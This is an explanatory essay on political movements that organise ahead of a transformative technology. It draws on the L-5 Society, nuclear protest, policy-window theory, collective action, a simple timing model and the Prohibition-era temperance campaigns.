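# Political movements organised before a transformative technology arrives, and how they have fared

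## What it means to organise before a technology arrives

Advance organising means building organisations, recruiting members and developing policy proposals before a technology exists or many people use it. A small American example dates from 1979, when a United Nations committee had just agreed a treaty on the Moon and its resources. Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* noted that nobody had walked on the Moon since 1972 and that neither superpower was likely to go back soon. The L-5 Society, some 3,000 people who hoped to live in space colonies, feared that the treaty would deter investors who might one day pay for lunar mining. According to Michaud's history of American space enthusiasts, *Reaching for the High Frontier* (1986), the society hired a Washington lobbyist, spent less than $100,000 and had its members telephone, write to and visit Congress. In November two senior senators urged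 the State Department not to sign the treaty, and the department suspended action on it.

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change the economy, politics or human life on a large scale. It does not have to exist yet. People organised for space colonies, for example, although nobody has built one.

Organisers have pursued three aims. Some want to bring a technology sooner, as the L-5 Society did. Others want to stop or delay one, as the Clamshell Alliance did when its members occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in 1977. The United States already had about 62 working reactors, but the Alliance counts as an early movement because the government was aiming for 500 by the end of the century. A third group largely assumes the technology will arrive and wants laws, institutions or incomes in place beforehand to prepare society for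 its effects.

In practice the aims overlap. With the Moon treaty, diplomats tried to prepare for lunar mining by setting rules before any began, and the L-5 Society fought those rules because it wanted the mining. The aims still need to be separated, because success means something different for each and because some probably attract supporters more easily than others. Michaud concluded from the treaty fight that it is easier to organise people against a threat than for a goal as general and distant as living in space. If he is right, campaigners who want to stop a technology start with an advantage over those who want to hasten it.

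### The forms it takes

A political party is the most demanding form of organisation. Under the California Secretary of State's rules, a new party can qualify for the ballot by petition or by registering supporters equal to 0.33 per cent of the state's registered voters. LibreTexts' *Parties on the California Ballot* puts that at 72,978 people for the March 2024 election. The party then needs candidates, money for each campaign, and results good enough to keep its place on the ballot, so its founders have to plan for several elections.

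A membership society can start with almost nothing. The L-5 Society had 126 members in November 1975. By 1984 it had about 9,500 members, more than 70 local chapters and a yearly budget of about a third of a million dollars, nearly all of it from dues. It relied mainly on volunteers. One of its leaders estimated that 300 members gave 20 or more hours a week, roughly the labour of 150 full-time staff, which was far more than the society could have paid for.

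A pressure group seeks to influence parties and officials without seeking office itself. It needs fewer supporters than a party, but it also needs people who know how a legislature works, who usually want salaries. In his activist handbook *The Movement Action Plan*, Moyer (1987) described the large American groups as centralised bodies with a board, a strong staff and a mass membership that carries out programmes decided nationally. He thought they won little until public opinion had shifted. Many pressure groups serve single-issue movements, which judge politicians and policies on that issue alone.

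These forms also strengthen each other. The L-5 Society's lobbyist, Leigh Ratiner, had contacts in Congress that its members lacked. Because he worked for them, he could tell congressional staff that he represented citizens concerned with principle rather than firms with money at stake.

A super PAC is a US political committee that needs no members. It may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give money to candidates or parties, and it must report its donors. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces super PACs to court decisions in 2010 and the election regulator's response to them. A few rich donors can fund one within a single election season, and it will probably last as long as they stay interested.

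An expert network, by contrast, has modest costs but a very long wait. Its members are researchers, officials and advisers who develop proposals and keep them in circulation. Policy scholars call such people policy entrepreneurs. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues use the political scientist John Kingdon's definition of them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". They need access to government more than they need numbers, and they need jobs that will support them through years when nobody asks for their advice.

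### Why the voting system matters

Whether a party is worth forming depends heavily on how a country turns votes into seats. Under plurality voting, used in Britain and most American elections, each district has one seat, which goes to the candidate with the most votes, and votes for everyone else elect nobody. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued that this system pushes a country towards two parties, and in *Factors in a Two-Party and Multiparty System* (1972) he described two effects through which it does so.

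Plurality voting hurts small parties in two ways. The first is mechanical. A party with thin support everywhere comes third in many districts and first in very few. In 1964 the British Liberals won 11.2 per cent of the votes and 1.4 per cent of the seats, an eighth of their proportional share. The second effect is psychological. Duverger imagined a district with 100,000 moderate voters and 80,000 communists. If the moderates split between two parties and the smaller one takes more than 20,000 votes, the larger is left with fewer than 80,000 and the communist wins. Moderate voters remember this at the next election, and some who prefer the weaker party abandon it.

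Proportional representation removes most of both effects, because parties win seats in proportion to their votes. In another of Duverger's examples, a party with 6 million votes and 300 seats splits into three equal parts, and each part keeps about 100 seats. A new party needs only the minimum share of votes set by law, so its sympathisers have less reason to fear wasting a vote. Two-round voting falls somewhere in between, since people can support a small party in the first round and regroup in the second.

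Duverger described this as a tendency among other forces, and there are large exceptions. The Electoral Reform Society's *Duvager's law* counted the parties with more than 2 per cent of the seats in countries that use plurality voting, averaged over the elections of 2000 to 2019. The United States had 2.0, but Canada had 4.1 and India 8.8. A small party can do well under plurality rules if its voters live close together. People united by a hope or fear about a technology are usually scattered, so a technology party is in about the worst position under these rules. Its failure in America or Britain is therefore weak evidence about how many people share its concerns. Likewise, it can win a seat or two in a proportional parliament without having much support.

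### Windows, triggers and opponents

Much of the case for starting early depends on the policy window, a short period in which politicians can make a change that was impossible before. In Kingdon's account, a window opens when three things coincide: people are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and policymakers have a motive to adopt it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves on before anyone can devise a solution from scratch, so somebody may need to have produced one in advance. Kingdon, quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, writes that successful policy entrepreneurs "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at ...". Cairney and Zahariadis also warn that most windows close before anyone has used them.

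The American drug law of 1962 is a clear example. According to the US drug regulator's official history, *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the industry in 1959 and introduced a bill on labelling and marketing. In 1962 Americans learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress passed Kefauver's bill unanimously that October, after it had gained provisions that the regulator, the FDA, drafted with thalidomide in mind. Three years of preparation had put a bill and a sponsor in place, but the disaster determined much of what the bill would do.

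Thalidomide was also a trigger event, one that suddenly brings many new people to a cause or forces politicians to respond to it. Moyer's examples include the arrest of Rosa Parks on a segregated Alabama bus in 1955. He insisted that such an event creates a movement only if organised opponents follow it at once with a campaign, so groups and networks must already exist. At Seabrook, 1,414 people went to jail for 12 days, and hundreds of new anti-nuclear groups formed in the following months. But residents near reactor sites had been fighting licences since the early 1970s, and the end of the Vietnam War had left experienced protesters free. In the debate over artificial intelligence, the usual term is "warning shot", which *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* defines as a major accident caused by an AI system that stops short of existential catastrophe.

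A trigger event can also prompt a movement's opponents to organise in response, which is called countermobilisation. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* compared 26 American gun-control groups with 29 gun-rights groups and found that both sides grew during policy fights and after shocking events, but the gun-rights side, which had steadier revenue, sustained its growth for longer. This suggests that, for a movement organising early, a reliable income matters more than a long membership list that empties between crises.

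An organisation that builds up something valuable risks capture, in which people with other aims take over its members, name or demands. Under plurality voting, even a party that can't win a seat can be worth capturing, because its candidates can draw votes away from a larger party. Minnesota's two cannabis parties had won enough votes that their candidates could get on the ballot without collecting signatures, as FOX 9's *Grassroots or Astroturf?* explained. In 2020 one of those candidates, Adam Weeks, told a friend in a voicemail obtained by the Star Tribune that Republicans had recruited him to "pull votes away" from a Democrat.

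Money also attracts newcomers. The Reform Party, which grew out of Ross Perot's 1992 campaign for the US presidency, was due $12.6 million in federal campaign funds in 2000, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Reform Party threatens to self-destruct* reported a split between Perot's loyalists and supporters of a newcomer, the conservative Pat Buchanan. Buchanan won the money in court. He then took less than 1 per cent of the vote, according to The Washington Times (2002), so the party lost its funding for 2004.

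The radical flank effect, which is the help or harm that a movement's radical groups do to its moderate ones, is harder to assess. In Britain in 2022, a wave of disruptive protests by Just Stop Oil appears to have helped the moderate group Friends of the Earth, whose support rose from 50.4 per cent before the protests to 53.7 per cent after them. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) gives these figures, but the Fund pays for climate campaigning and so has an interest in the result. Polls taken before and after a protest also can't rule out other causes.

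Experiments can test how a radical group affects support for a moderate one, though with some loss of realism. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two studies with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about a first activist group, whose methods and demands varied, and then about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same. In the climate study, average support for the moderate group was 73.2 when the first group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it did not. Radical demands on their own made little difference. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge makes a favourable contrast more likely.

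Other studies suggest that a movement takes a risk if it relies on its radicals to make its moderates look reasonable. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found that such tactics did not benefit a moderate group and reduced support for climate policies themselves. Lukas Mayrhofer and colleagues studied two years of German climate protest, and their results, described in WWTF's *Relationship Status* (2026), suggest that the effect depends on the audience.

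### Judging whether it worked

Four questions apply to each movement: what existed before the decisive moment, what the movement gained, whether the gain lasted, and what would probably have happened without the movement.

The first test separates advance organising from the rush that follows a crisis. It includes the groups that challenged reactor licences before 1977 but excludes the hundreds that formed after Seabrook. On the second test, Kolb cautions in *Protest and Opportunities* that movements have many kinds of outcome, including budget shifts, media coverage and public support for a principle. The sociologist William Gamson used only two measures, acceptance of the group and new advantages for the people it represents. The third test can reverse a verdict on the second, because gains may not last. The Reform Party won public funding but lost it after one bad election, whereas the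 1962 drug law still governed American medicines when the FDA marked the law's fiftieth anniversary.

The fourth test is the hardest, as the Moon treaty shows. The L-5 Society counted the outcome as its victory, but Michaud judged that Congress objected mainly because the treaty resembled proposed limits on seabed mining, where American companies had interests at stake. Aerospace companies also advertised against the treaty, and as of March 1980, according to the L5 News' *Moon Treaty Update* (1980), no member of Congress had come out in its favour. An early activist in the society told Michaud, "L-5 was the tail on a very large dog." However, the American delegate had voted for the treaty in committee, and the society's lobbyist drafted the letter that the senators sent. Most likely, the society raised the alarm early among people who had their own reasons to act on it.

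Dates can help show whether a movement caused an outcome. Moyer credited the anti-nuclear movement's take-off to the Seabrook occupation of 1977, but his figures show that the number of American reactors operating or planned had already fallen from 260 to 237 in the two years before. Local opponents may deserve some credit for that decline, but the mass movement came too late to have caused it. Causation can also run in reverse. Simpson and colleagues note that a radical group may turn to extreme tactics because a moderate one is already gaining support, and an observer who looks only at the result will credit the radicals.

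The selection of movements for study can also mislead. If 100 groups form, five get what they want, and historians write about those five and five of the more colourful failures, readers will see a success rate of one in two instead of one in twenty. Space enthusiasts' groups are a real example of this survivorship bias. In April 1976 the L-5 Society published a list of other organisations devoted to space colonies. One of them, Space Colonization Now, claimed 400 members, more than three times as many as L-5 had five months earlier. Most of the early groups closed or stayed small and local.

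The bias distorts explanations as well as success rates. Moyer drew his eight stages from movements that had succeeded. In the second stage, small groups spend years losing in hearings and courts while hardly anyone notices, and he admitted that this might go on indefinitely. A group in that position can't tell from the model whether it is early or failing, because Moyer didn't draw on movements that never left that stage. Enthusiasm, a gifted founder and a detailed programme may likewise be just as common among forgotten groups as among survivors. Famous cases can show how early organising produced a result, but measuring how often it does requires choosing groups without knowing how they ended.

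## The arguments for and against organising early

Famous cases can't show how often early organising works, so much of the dispute about it draws on general theories of politics and technology. Current objections, such as Anton Leicht's to a mass movement for AI safety, often have older counterparts in these theories. Most of the theorists were writing about something else, such as trade unions, pollution or welfare payments, and their theories tend to favour some kinds of early work and count against others.

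### Control before knowledge

The best-known reason for acting early comes from the British scholar David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can control a technology while it is young, but know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

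The early ignorance is hard to avoid because, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, young technologies are still changing, and their effects show only as people deploy them, scale them up and build them into economic life. The later difficulty comes from what Collingridge called entrenchment, which makes a mature technology hard to reshape even when everyone can see what it does. He also blamed competition, because rival firms or countries can become so committed to one picture of the future that they compete to perfect it and stop looking at alternatives.

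Anyone who accepts this has a reason to organise at once, because a rule that costs an industry little in its first year may cost it far more in its twentieth, and the industry will then fight it harder. Collingridge's case studies suggest that this reason is strongest for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He identified these among the features that make a technology hard to correct, after studying nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Organisers can often see these features in a plan years before they could see any harm.

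The dilemma is also an argument against organising early. A movement that forms early has to choose its demands when people know least about the technology. Those demands then attract members who may not want to change them. Campaigners who hope to hasten a technology face the same problem as those who fear it, since nobody has yet seen its benefits either. If early demands are easy to win and likely to be wrong, a movement may quickly get something it later regrets.

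Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct cheaply. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing many small units over a few large ones, and favouring low fixed costs where nobody knows what a mistake would cost to undo. He also thought that experience with similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes before they knew much about a particular technology. On this view, an early movement has a stronger case when it asks for monitoring, alternatives or a pause before a huge commitment than when it asks for detailed rules about harms that nobody has observed. The same standard would also count against a crash programme to build the technology.

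Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to identify the affected people in advance, or how they could gain influence over decisions against more powerful interests. This gap matters for early organising because most workers who will lose their jobs to a machine that hasn't been built yet don't know they have anything to organise about.

### Having a proposal ready

Kingdon's theory of policy windows, from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), makes the narrower claim that policy proposals have to be developed beforehand. It builds on the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains, problems, solutions, participants and chances to decide often exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon likewise treated problems, policies and politics as separate streams, so a crisis doesn't guarantee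 a good policy response. The proposals most likely to survive are well thought through, technically workable and easy for officials to put into practice, and developing them takes time.

A policy analyst interviewed by Kingdon compared advocates to "surfers waiting for the big wave" (quoted in Crossley, 2022, *The opening of a policy window*). Surfers have to be in the water, ready to paddle, before the wave comes. Power to Persuade concludes from the same image that advocates' surroundings probably matter more than anything they do. Both readings can be right, because preparation may decide who benefits from a policy window while having almost no influence over whether one opens.

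Since the streams are separate, a proposal may also pass because of a problem it was never meant to solve, as Kefauver's drug bill did after thalidomide. People who prepare a policy early can't choose the event that gets it passed, and they may have to rewrite it in a hurry when that event happens.

Campaigners may also have to argue over what an event means. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) describes Kingdon's framework as one for ambiguous situations, in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. An accident with a new machine might look like a reason to ban the machine, to license its operators or to build a better one. Officials are more likely to see the accident as the campaigners do if they heard the campaigners' argument before it happened.

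Kingdon's argument supports organising a small network of experts, but offers little support for a party or a mass membership. The Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows* advises having the problem well documented and the proposal ready. Documenting the problem may be impossible for a technology that does not exist yet, because its harms haven't happened.

The theory is also better at describing policy change than at proving that preparation helps. Cairney (2017) complains that most scholars apply it superficially and do not connect its concepts to their results. Since observers usually recognise a window after someone has used it, successful entrepreneurs look well prepared almost by definition.

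### Friedman's shelf of ideas

The economist Milton Friedman made a similar case when he wrote that in a crisis, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around." Campaigners of every kind now repeat the sentence. Carolina Journal's *Placing Milton Friedman's famous crisis comment in context* notes that it comes from the preface he added in 1982 to Friedman (1962), *Capitalism and Freedom*, and is missing from the original edition. In that preface, he described the job of people like himself as developing alternatives and keeping them available "until the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable".

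In the preface, Friedman claimed less for that job than the quotation suggests. He recalled that no major American newspaper or news magazine had reviewed the book when it appeared, and he denied that it or any similar book had since changed public opinion. He thought experience had changed it, and listed the Vietnam War, inflation, high taxes and the disappointments of the Soviet Union and China. As evidence, he noted that Barry Goldwater lost overwhelmingly in 1964 and Ronald Reagan won overwhelmingly in 1980 with what Friedman considered essentially the same programme.

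The 1962 edition listed fourteen government activities that he considered unjustified. Some twenty years later, he noted that the government had given up only one of them, the military draft, and that policy in many of the other areas had moved further from his principles. The draft may have been the exception because it was the only item on the list that a large and motivated public wanted to end. He recalled a debate at the University of Wisconsin in the late 1960s in which his opponent read the list aloud to make him look ridiculous. This worked until the opponent reached conscription, when the students burst into applause.

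The economist Edward Lopez, according to Carolina Journal, denies that Friedman thought reform was impossible without a crisis. He reads Friedman as saying that strong ideas are needed to overcome the inertia of existing arrangements. That reading is generous, since Friedman wrote in the preface that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change. On either reading, Friedman gives people a reason to write their ideas down and keep them in print, but much less reason to hope that an early campaign will make change come sooner.

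### Lasting through the quiet years

If the wait is long, somebody has to keep the cause going. In her 1989 work on the National Woman's Party, the sociologist Verta Taylor called the party an abeyance structure, an organisation that preserves a movement's people, aims and identity while the political climate is hostile. The party had fought for American women's right to vote and carried on after winning it. It had 60,000 members in the last years of that campaign, about 4,000 in 1945 and 1,400 by 1952, of whom only 200 counted as active. The press treated feminists as neurotics, and according to Taylor no other organisation still called itself feminist.

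The party nevertheless had more influence than its size would suggest. Taylor credits its members with a crucial part in President Kennedy's creation of a commission on the status of women in 1961 and in adding sex to the Civil Rights Act of 1964's ban on employment discrimination. When a new mass movement arose, four of the ten people who signed the founding statement of the National Organization for Women came from the party. The party's headquarters in Washington later housed lobbyists and researchers.

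The party survived partly by staying small and exclusive. Its leaders resisted pressure to expand in 1947 and 1953, and lost members over it. One member called the party "an 'elect body' with a single point of agreement". Internal critics complained that its leader, Alice Paul, ran it autocratically and looked down on ordinary women. Such a group may last for decades and still be bad at recruiting when the opportunity comes. In the 1960s, other organisations did most of the recruiting.

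Taylor's case fits advance organising imperfectly, because the National Woman's Party inherited its members, reputation and building from a mass movement that had already won a victory. A society founded to prepare for a technology that does not yet exist has no such inheritance. It has to attract its first members during the quiet years, which the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action suggests is difficult.

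Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, disputed the assumption that people with a shared interest will naturally organise to pursue it. If a campaign wins cleaner air or a better law, everyone affected benefits, including those who did nothing. One person's dues make almost no difference to the outcome, so a self-interested person keeps the money and hopes others will pay, which is known as the free-rider problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes it as a prisoner's dilemma with many players: each does better by holding back, whatever the others do, but all do worse when everyone holds back. Olson argued that large groups would fail in this way, even if every member agreed on the goal and how to reach it, unless somebody compelled them to contribute or rewarded them separately for doing so.

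Collective action is even harder when the benefit is far in the future. The political theorist Michael Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, traces this point to David Hume, who partly anticipated Olson on the effects of group size and also allowed for people's habit of discounting future benefits. Delay matters more in small groups, where Olson expected some voluntary action, than in very large ones, where a selfish member would not have contributed anyway. Suppose a law would be worth $1 million to each of ten firms and lobbying for it costs $600,000. Any one firm would gain by paying the whole cost. But if the benefit is 20 years away and the firms discount the future at 5 per cent a year, it is worth only about $377,000 to each of them today, and none will pay alone.

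Olson's theory also suggests a remedy. He argued that large pressure groups get their members as a by-product of other activities, so an early movement needs to give people something now. The L-5 Society had a magazine and local chapters, which presumably appealed to people who would never live in a space colony. But the magazine is unlikely to explain why some volunteers gave the society 20 hours a week, and Olson did not claim to explain people like them. His book concerns organisations with an important economic side, and he wrote that his theory was "not particularly useful" for studying religious and philanthropic groups. Movements that hope to save or transform the world often resemble those groups. The free-rider problem therefore explains the behaviour of industries and workers better than that of believers. Early movements have reason to expect a small, committed membership and organised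 opposition from a few companies with a great deal at stake.

### A public that loses interest

If a movement waits for public concern before organising, that concern may not last long. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" that many American problems go through. At first only experts and interest groups worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which also becomes euphoric about how quickly society can solve the problem. Later, people realise what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Discouragement, anxiety and boredom follow, another issue takes over, and the original problem gets little attention for a long time, apart from occasional revivals of interest.

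Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the issue-attention cycle if it hurt a minority, if it arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful few, and if it did not stay exciting. An emerging technology may well meet all three conditions. People who organise before a technology arrives may also have no present victims to point to, whereas poverty and racism, Downs's own examples, were doing great harm before the public noticed them.

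This seems like a reason not to spend years recruiting a public that will lose interest, but Downs also noted that the agencies and programmes governments create while interest is high almost always persist. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which still existed after poverty had faded as a central public issue. This favours preparation, because a movement with a plan ready in the second stage might get an institution created before the public reaches the third.

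*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of this using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, sorted by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade for these changes, usually during or just after the peak of public concern. In defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport, activity averaged 66 per cent more after the peak decade than before it. So governments seem to stay active on an issue after public concern has faded.

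Housing also peaked in the 1940s, but it is not among those five areas because Peters and Hogwood's data put 17 per cent of its changes in the 1930s and an average of about 16 per cent in each of the three decades after the peak. They also concede that a government can reorganise an agency without changing what it does. Their figures support the claim that institutions outlast attention in many fields, but they can't show that the institutions solved anything or that early campaigners shaped them.

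### Dues cards and disruption

The political scientist Frances Fox Piven and the sociologist Richard Cloward went further than Olson or Downs, arguing in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that building organisations can do harm. They examined four American movements, of unemployed people and industrial workers in the 1930s, and of black southerners and welfare recipients after the Second World War. In their account, poor people won concessions by mass defiance, through strikes, civil disobedience and riots. They wrote that "when workers erupted in strikes, organizers collected dues cards", and argued that the organisers who rushed in to enrol people usually weakened that defiance.

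They argue that organisers believe a permanent mass membership brings power, so when unrest breaks out, organisers draw people off the streets and into meetings. A permanent organisation needs money and recognition, which poor members can't supply, so its leaders turn to officials and other powerful people. Those people help willingly, because they have less to fear from an organisation than from a riot, but they lose interest when the unrest ends. Most of the organisations then collapse. By this account, the survivors last because they have given up opposing the people they depend on.

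Dissent's *Disruption, Organization, and Reform* questioned the evidence, noting that many of the cities with the highest relief spending, such as Rochester and Buffalo, never appear in the book's discussion of protest. If disruption won relief, those cities should have seen a lot of it. The historian Eric Hobsbawm accepted much of the analysis but replied that the poor also need policies and bodies that can carry them out. Piven and Cloward themselves acknowledged that the industrial unions of the 1930s had become permanent and useful, which they attributed to the workers' position in mass-production industries.

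Piven and Cloward's argument fits advance organising imperfectly. They criticised what organisers do during an upheaval, and a group founded years earlier could have finished its constitution and membership forms before the upheaval began. They also wrote about people whose only power was to disrupt, whereas engineers, patients' families and rich donors have other means. Their point about money applies most easily. An organisation that has to pay its staff through ten quiet years needs sponsors, and for a new technology the likeliest sponsors include the companies developing it and the government departments that support it.

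Piven and Cloward also doubted that organisers create the moments when protest becomes possible. They thought these moments come from wider social dislocation. The sociologist Jack Goldstone similarly linked the timing of American movements' successes more to national crises than to organisation.

### When the forecast fails

Advance organising depends on a forecast, which may be wrong. Piven and Cloward give the example of Marx, who expected the growth of capitalist industry to produce a revolutionary working class. It did not. They accuse later left-wing intellectuals of clinging to this nineteenth-century picture and dismissing actual protest movements for having what they saw as the wrong people, strategies and demands. The failed prediction made the movement's own thinkers worse at recognising opportunities.

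Organising early may also damage a movement's credibility with outsiders, though this is hard to measure. A forecast with a date helps recruitment because it gives people a reason to act this year, but opponents can ridicule the movement if the date passes and the technology hasn't arrived. If it comes 20 years late, politicians who remember the first alarm may ignore the second, and they may dismiss a sound proposal along with the failed forecast. When a precaution against a danger works, campaigners have no disaster to point to, and their warning can look like a false alarm.

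Early organisers can still talk about the future. Friedman's fourteen items had no dates, so nobody could declare them expired, and they remained usable through two decades of neglect. But they also lacked urgency. A movement that says "be ready whenever this comes" will probably attract fewer people than one that says "five years left".

### A worked illustration

A hypothetical example shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose policy windows open at random, at an average rate of one every ten years, and an organisation takes four years to build. The chance that no window opens in those four years is e^(−0.4), or about 67 per cent, so the chance that one opens before the organisation is ready is about 33 per cent.

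Suppose that a finished organisation loses strength at a rate of 0.15 a year, as members leave and donors stop giving. After t years it has e^(−0.15t) of its original strength. Averaging this over all the dates on which the window might open gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.15), so an organisation that is ready in time has, on average, 40 per cent of its strength left when the window opens. Allowing for the one chance in three of being too late, an organisation started today would have on average 67 per cent of 40 per cent, or about 27 per cent, of full strength.

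The rate of loss is plausible. The National Woman's Party shrank from 4,000 members to 1,400 between 1945 and 1952, a rate of almost exactly 0.15 a year.

The alternative is to wait until a window opens and then build quickly. Waiting gives the better result if a late starter can reach more than 27 per cent of full strength before the window closes, and it also avoids having to sustain a movement through the quiet years. The threshold varies considerably with the rates.

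| Window rate per year | Years to build | Rate of loss per year | Chance the window comes first | Expected strength if ready | Waiting is better if a late starter can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.15 | 33% | 40% | more than 27% |
| 0.02 | 4 | 0.15 | 8% | 12% | more than 11% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.15 | 70% | 67% | more than 20% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.15 | 10% | 40% | more than 36% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.03 | 33% | 77% | more than 52% |

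When windows are rare, the organisation has usually withered before one opens, and when they are frequent, the first tends to arrive before the organisation is finished. Starting early looks best in the last row, where the organisation hardly decays. This gives some support to the case for the small, stubborn groups that Taylor described. A core with half the strength of a mass organisation and a loss rate of 0.03 would have an expected strength of about 38 per cent of the larger body's starting level. That is nearly the same as the larger body's own expected strength, and the core would probably cost far less to run.

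Timing also matters if no window can open before a certain date, perhaps because the technology doesn't work yet. At the original rates, an organisation that is ready on that date can expect to have 40 per cent of its strength when the window opens. One that is ready ten years early can expect 9 per cent, while one that is ready four years late still averages 27 per cent. Each year early reduces expected strength at the loss rate, and each year late reduces it at the window rate, so being late is the safer mistake whenever organisations fade faster than windows arrive. With a loss rate of 0.03, however, being ten years early (57 per cent) is better than being four years late (52 per cent).

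The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It allows for only one window and assumes that organisers cannot influence when it opens. It assumes that late starters begin from nothing, although the groups that formed after Seabrook could learn from earlier opponents of reactors. It also assumes that a movement weakens as it loses members. The National Woman's Party had lost almost 98 per cent of its suffrage-era members by 1952, but its activists still helped to change federal law in 1964.

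## The Prohibition Party and the Anti-Saloon League, 1869 to 1933

Alcohol was already an old technology in nineteenth-century America, and people who campaigned against it could point to victims in every town. Their campaign is useful here because two organisations used different means to seek the same thing, a national ban on making and selling drink. The Prohibition Party ran its own candidates for office, while the Anti-Saloon League told its supporters which Republican or Democrat to vote for. The ban became part of the Constitution in 1919 and was repealed in 1933.

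### A party with the balance of power

Nearly 500 delegates from 20 states founded the Prohibition Party in Chicago in September 1869. The party first sought prohibition through state and national legislation, and from 1876 through a constitutional amendment. The political scientists Ley and Clayton, in *Constitutional Choices*, class it as a single-issue party in these years, although its 1872 platform also favoured votes for women and the direct election of senators. Its presidential vote grew quickly in the 1880s, and its share of the vote peaked in 1892.

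| Election | Votes for the Prohibition candidate | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1872 | 5,607 | 0.1% |
| 1880 | 10,364 | 0.11% |
| 1884 | 147,482 | 1.50% |
| 1888 | 249,819 | 2.20% |
| 1892 | 270,879 | 2.24% |
| 1896 | 131,312 | 0.94% |
| 1904 | 259,102 | 1.92% |
| 1916 | 221,302 | 1.19% |
| 1920 | 188,787 | 0.71% |
| 1928 | 20,101 | 0.05% |

These numbers are small, but in both 1884 and 1888 the party's share of the national vote was more than double the gap between the Republican and the Democrat. In 1884 the Democrat, Grover Cleveland, carried New York by fewer votes than the Prohibition candidate won there, and critics accused the party of handing Cleveland the presidency. If they were right, prohibitionists had helped elect the candidate whose party was less favourable to their cause, since the Democratic platform that year opposed "all sumptuary laws", meaning laws against private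 indulgences such as drink.

Republicans responded by putting temperance into their platforms in the late 1880s and early 1890s, when the Prohibition Party's leverage was greatest, but they never endorsed a prohibition amendment and they dropped the subject after 1896. Ley and Clayton explain that the issue divided both major parties' voters. Republican voters included pious northern Protestants, but also wealthy city-dwellers who disliked prohibition laws. Democratic voters included Catholic immigrants in the northern cities, but also Baptists and Methodists in the South. A national leader who adopted the Prohibition Party's demand could expect to lose supporters as well as gain them.

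The party also disagreed about how far to campaign on issues other than alcohol. In 1892 it took up railway regulation, veterans' pensions and the money supply, partly to attract supporters of the new Populist Party. Four years later its convention split between "narrow gaugers", who wanted a platform about alcohol alone, and "broad gaugers", who wanted to include other causes. The narrow gaugers won, their opponents walked out, and the party's vote fell by half. Its most prominent later victory came in 1916, when Sidney Catts, a Democrat who had lost his party's primary, used the Prohibition line on the ballot to become governor of Florida while remaining a Democrat.

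The party has nominated a presidential candidate at every election since 1872. In 2024 its candidate won 1,144 votes.

### How the League worked

Howard Hyde Russell, a lawyer turned minister, founded the Anti-Saloon League in Oberlin, Ohio, in 1893, and it became a national body in 1895. At first, Russell and other leaders had to raise the money for their own support, according to Westerville Public Library's *Growing Influence*. By 1908, however, only four states lacked a league.

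The Anti-Saloon League started with a narrow target, the saloon. In *The Saloon Problem and Social Reform*, the sociologist Barker (1905) set out the wider anti-saloon movement's reasoning that the drink habit was a personal matter for moral persuasion, while the drink trade was a social problem for the law. People who disagreed about whether a man might have a glass of beer at home could still agree to close the saloon. The League similarly judged politicians by how they voted, regardless of what they drank.

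Churches supplied the audience and much of the money, and the number cooperating with the League more than doubled between 1905 and 1915. Working through churches did much to solve the free-rider problem that Olson described, because congregations already met every week for their own reasons and the League needed only the use of a Sunday service. *Going Dry* (Humanities, 2011) describes how the League hired lawyers, statisticians, publicists and researchers with contributions from tens of thousands of churches and from the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller. The League also owned a publishing company that printed millions of items.

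The staff then looked for campaigns they could win, starting with "local option" laws, which let the voters of a town or county ban saloons there. By 1913 nearly half the area of the United States was dry, though the League had much less success in the big cities.

The League's main tactic was to ask candidates to commit to supporting its bills, then back those who agreed, whatever their party, and campaign against those who refused or broke their word. (AI super PACs used the same method of reward and punishment in the 2026 US elections.) Russell said the League existed "for the purpose of administering political retribution". Opponents could expect floods of telegrams, attacks in the dry press and private investigators looking into their lives.

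This suited a minority better than a party did, because a voter who switches to the main opponent changes the gap between the two candidates by two votes, while one who leaves for a third party changes it by only one. Suppose a legislator is heading for a win by 52 per cent to 48, and 3 per cent of the voters, all of them the legislator's supporters, care about drink above everything else. If they vote for a Prohibition candidate, the legislator still wins by 49 to 48. If they vote for the main opponent, the legislator loses by 49 to 51. In a referendum on drink alone, they would cast only 3 per cent of the vote.

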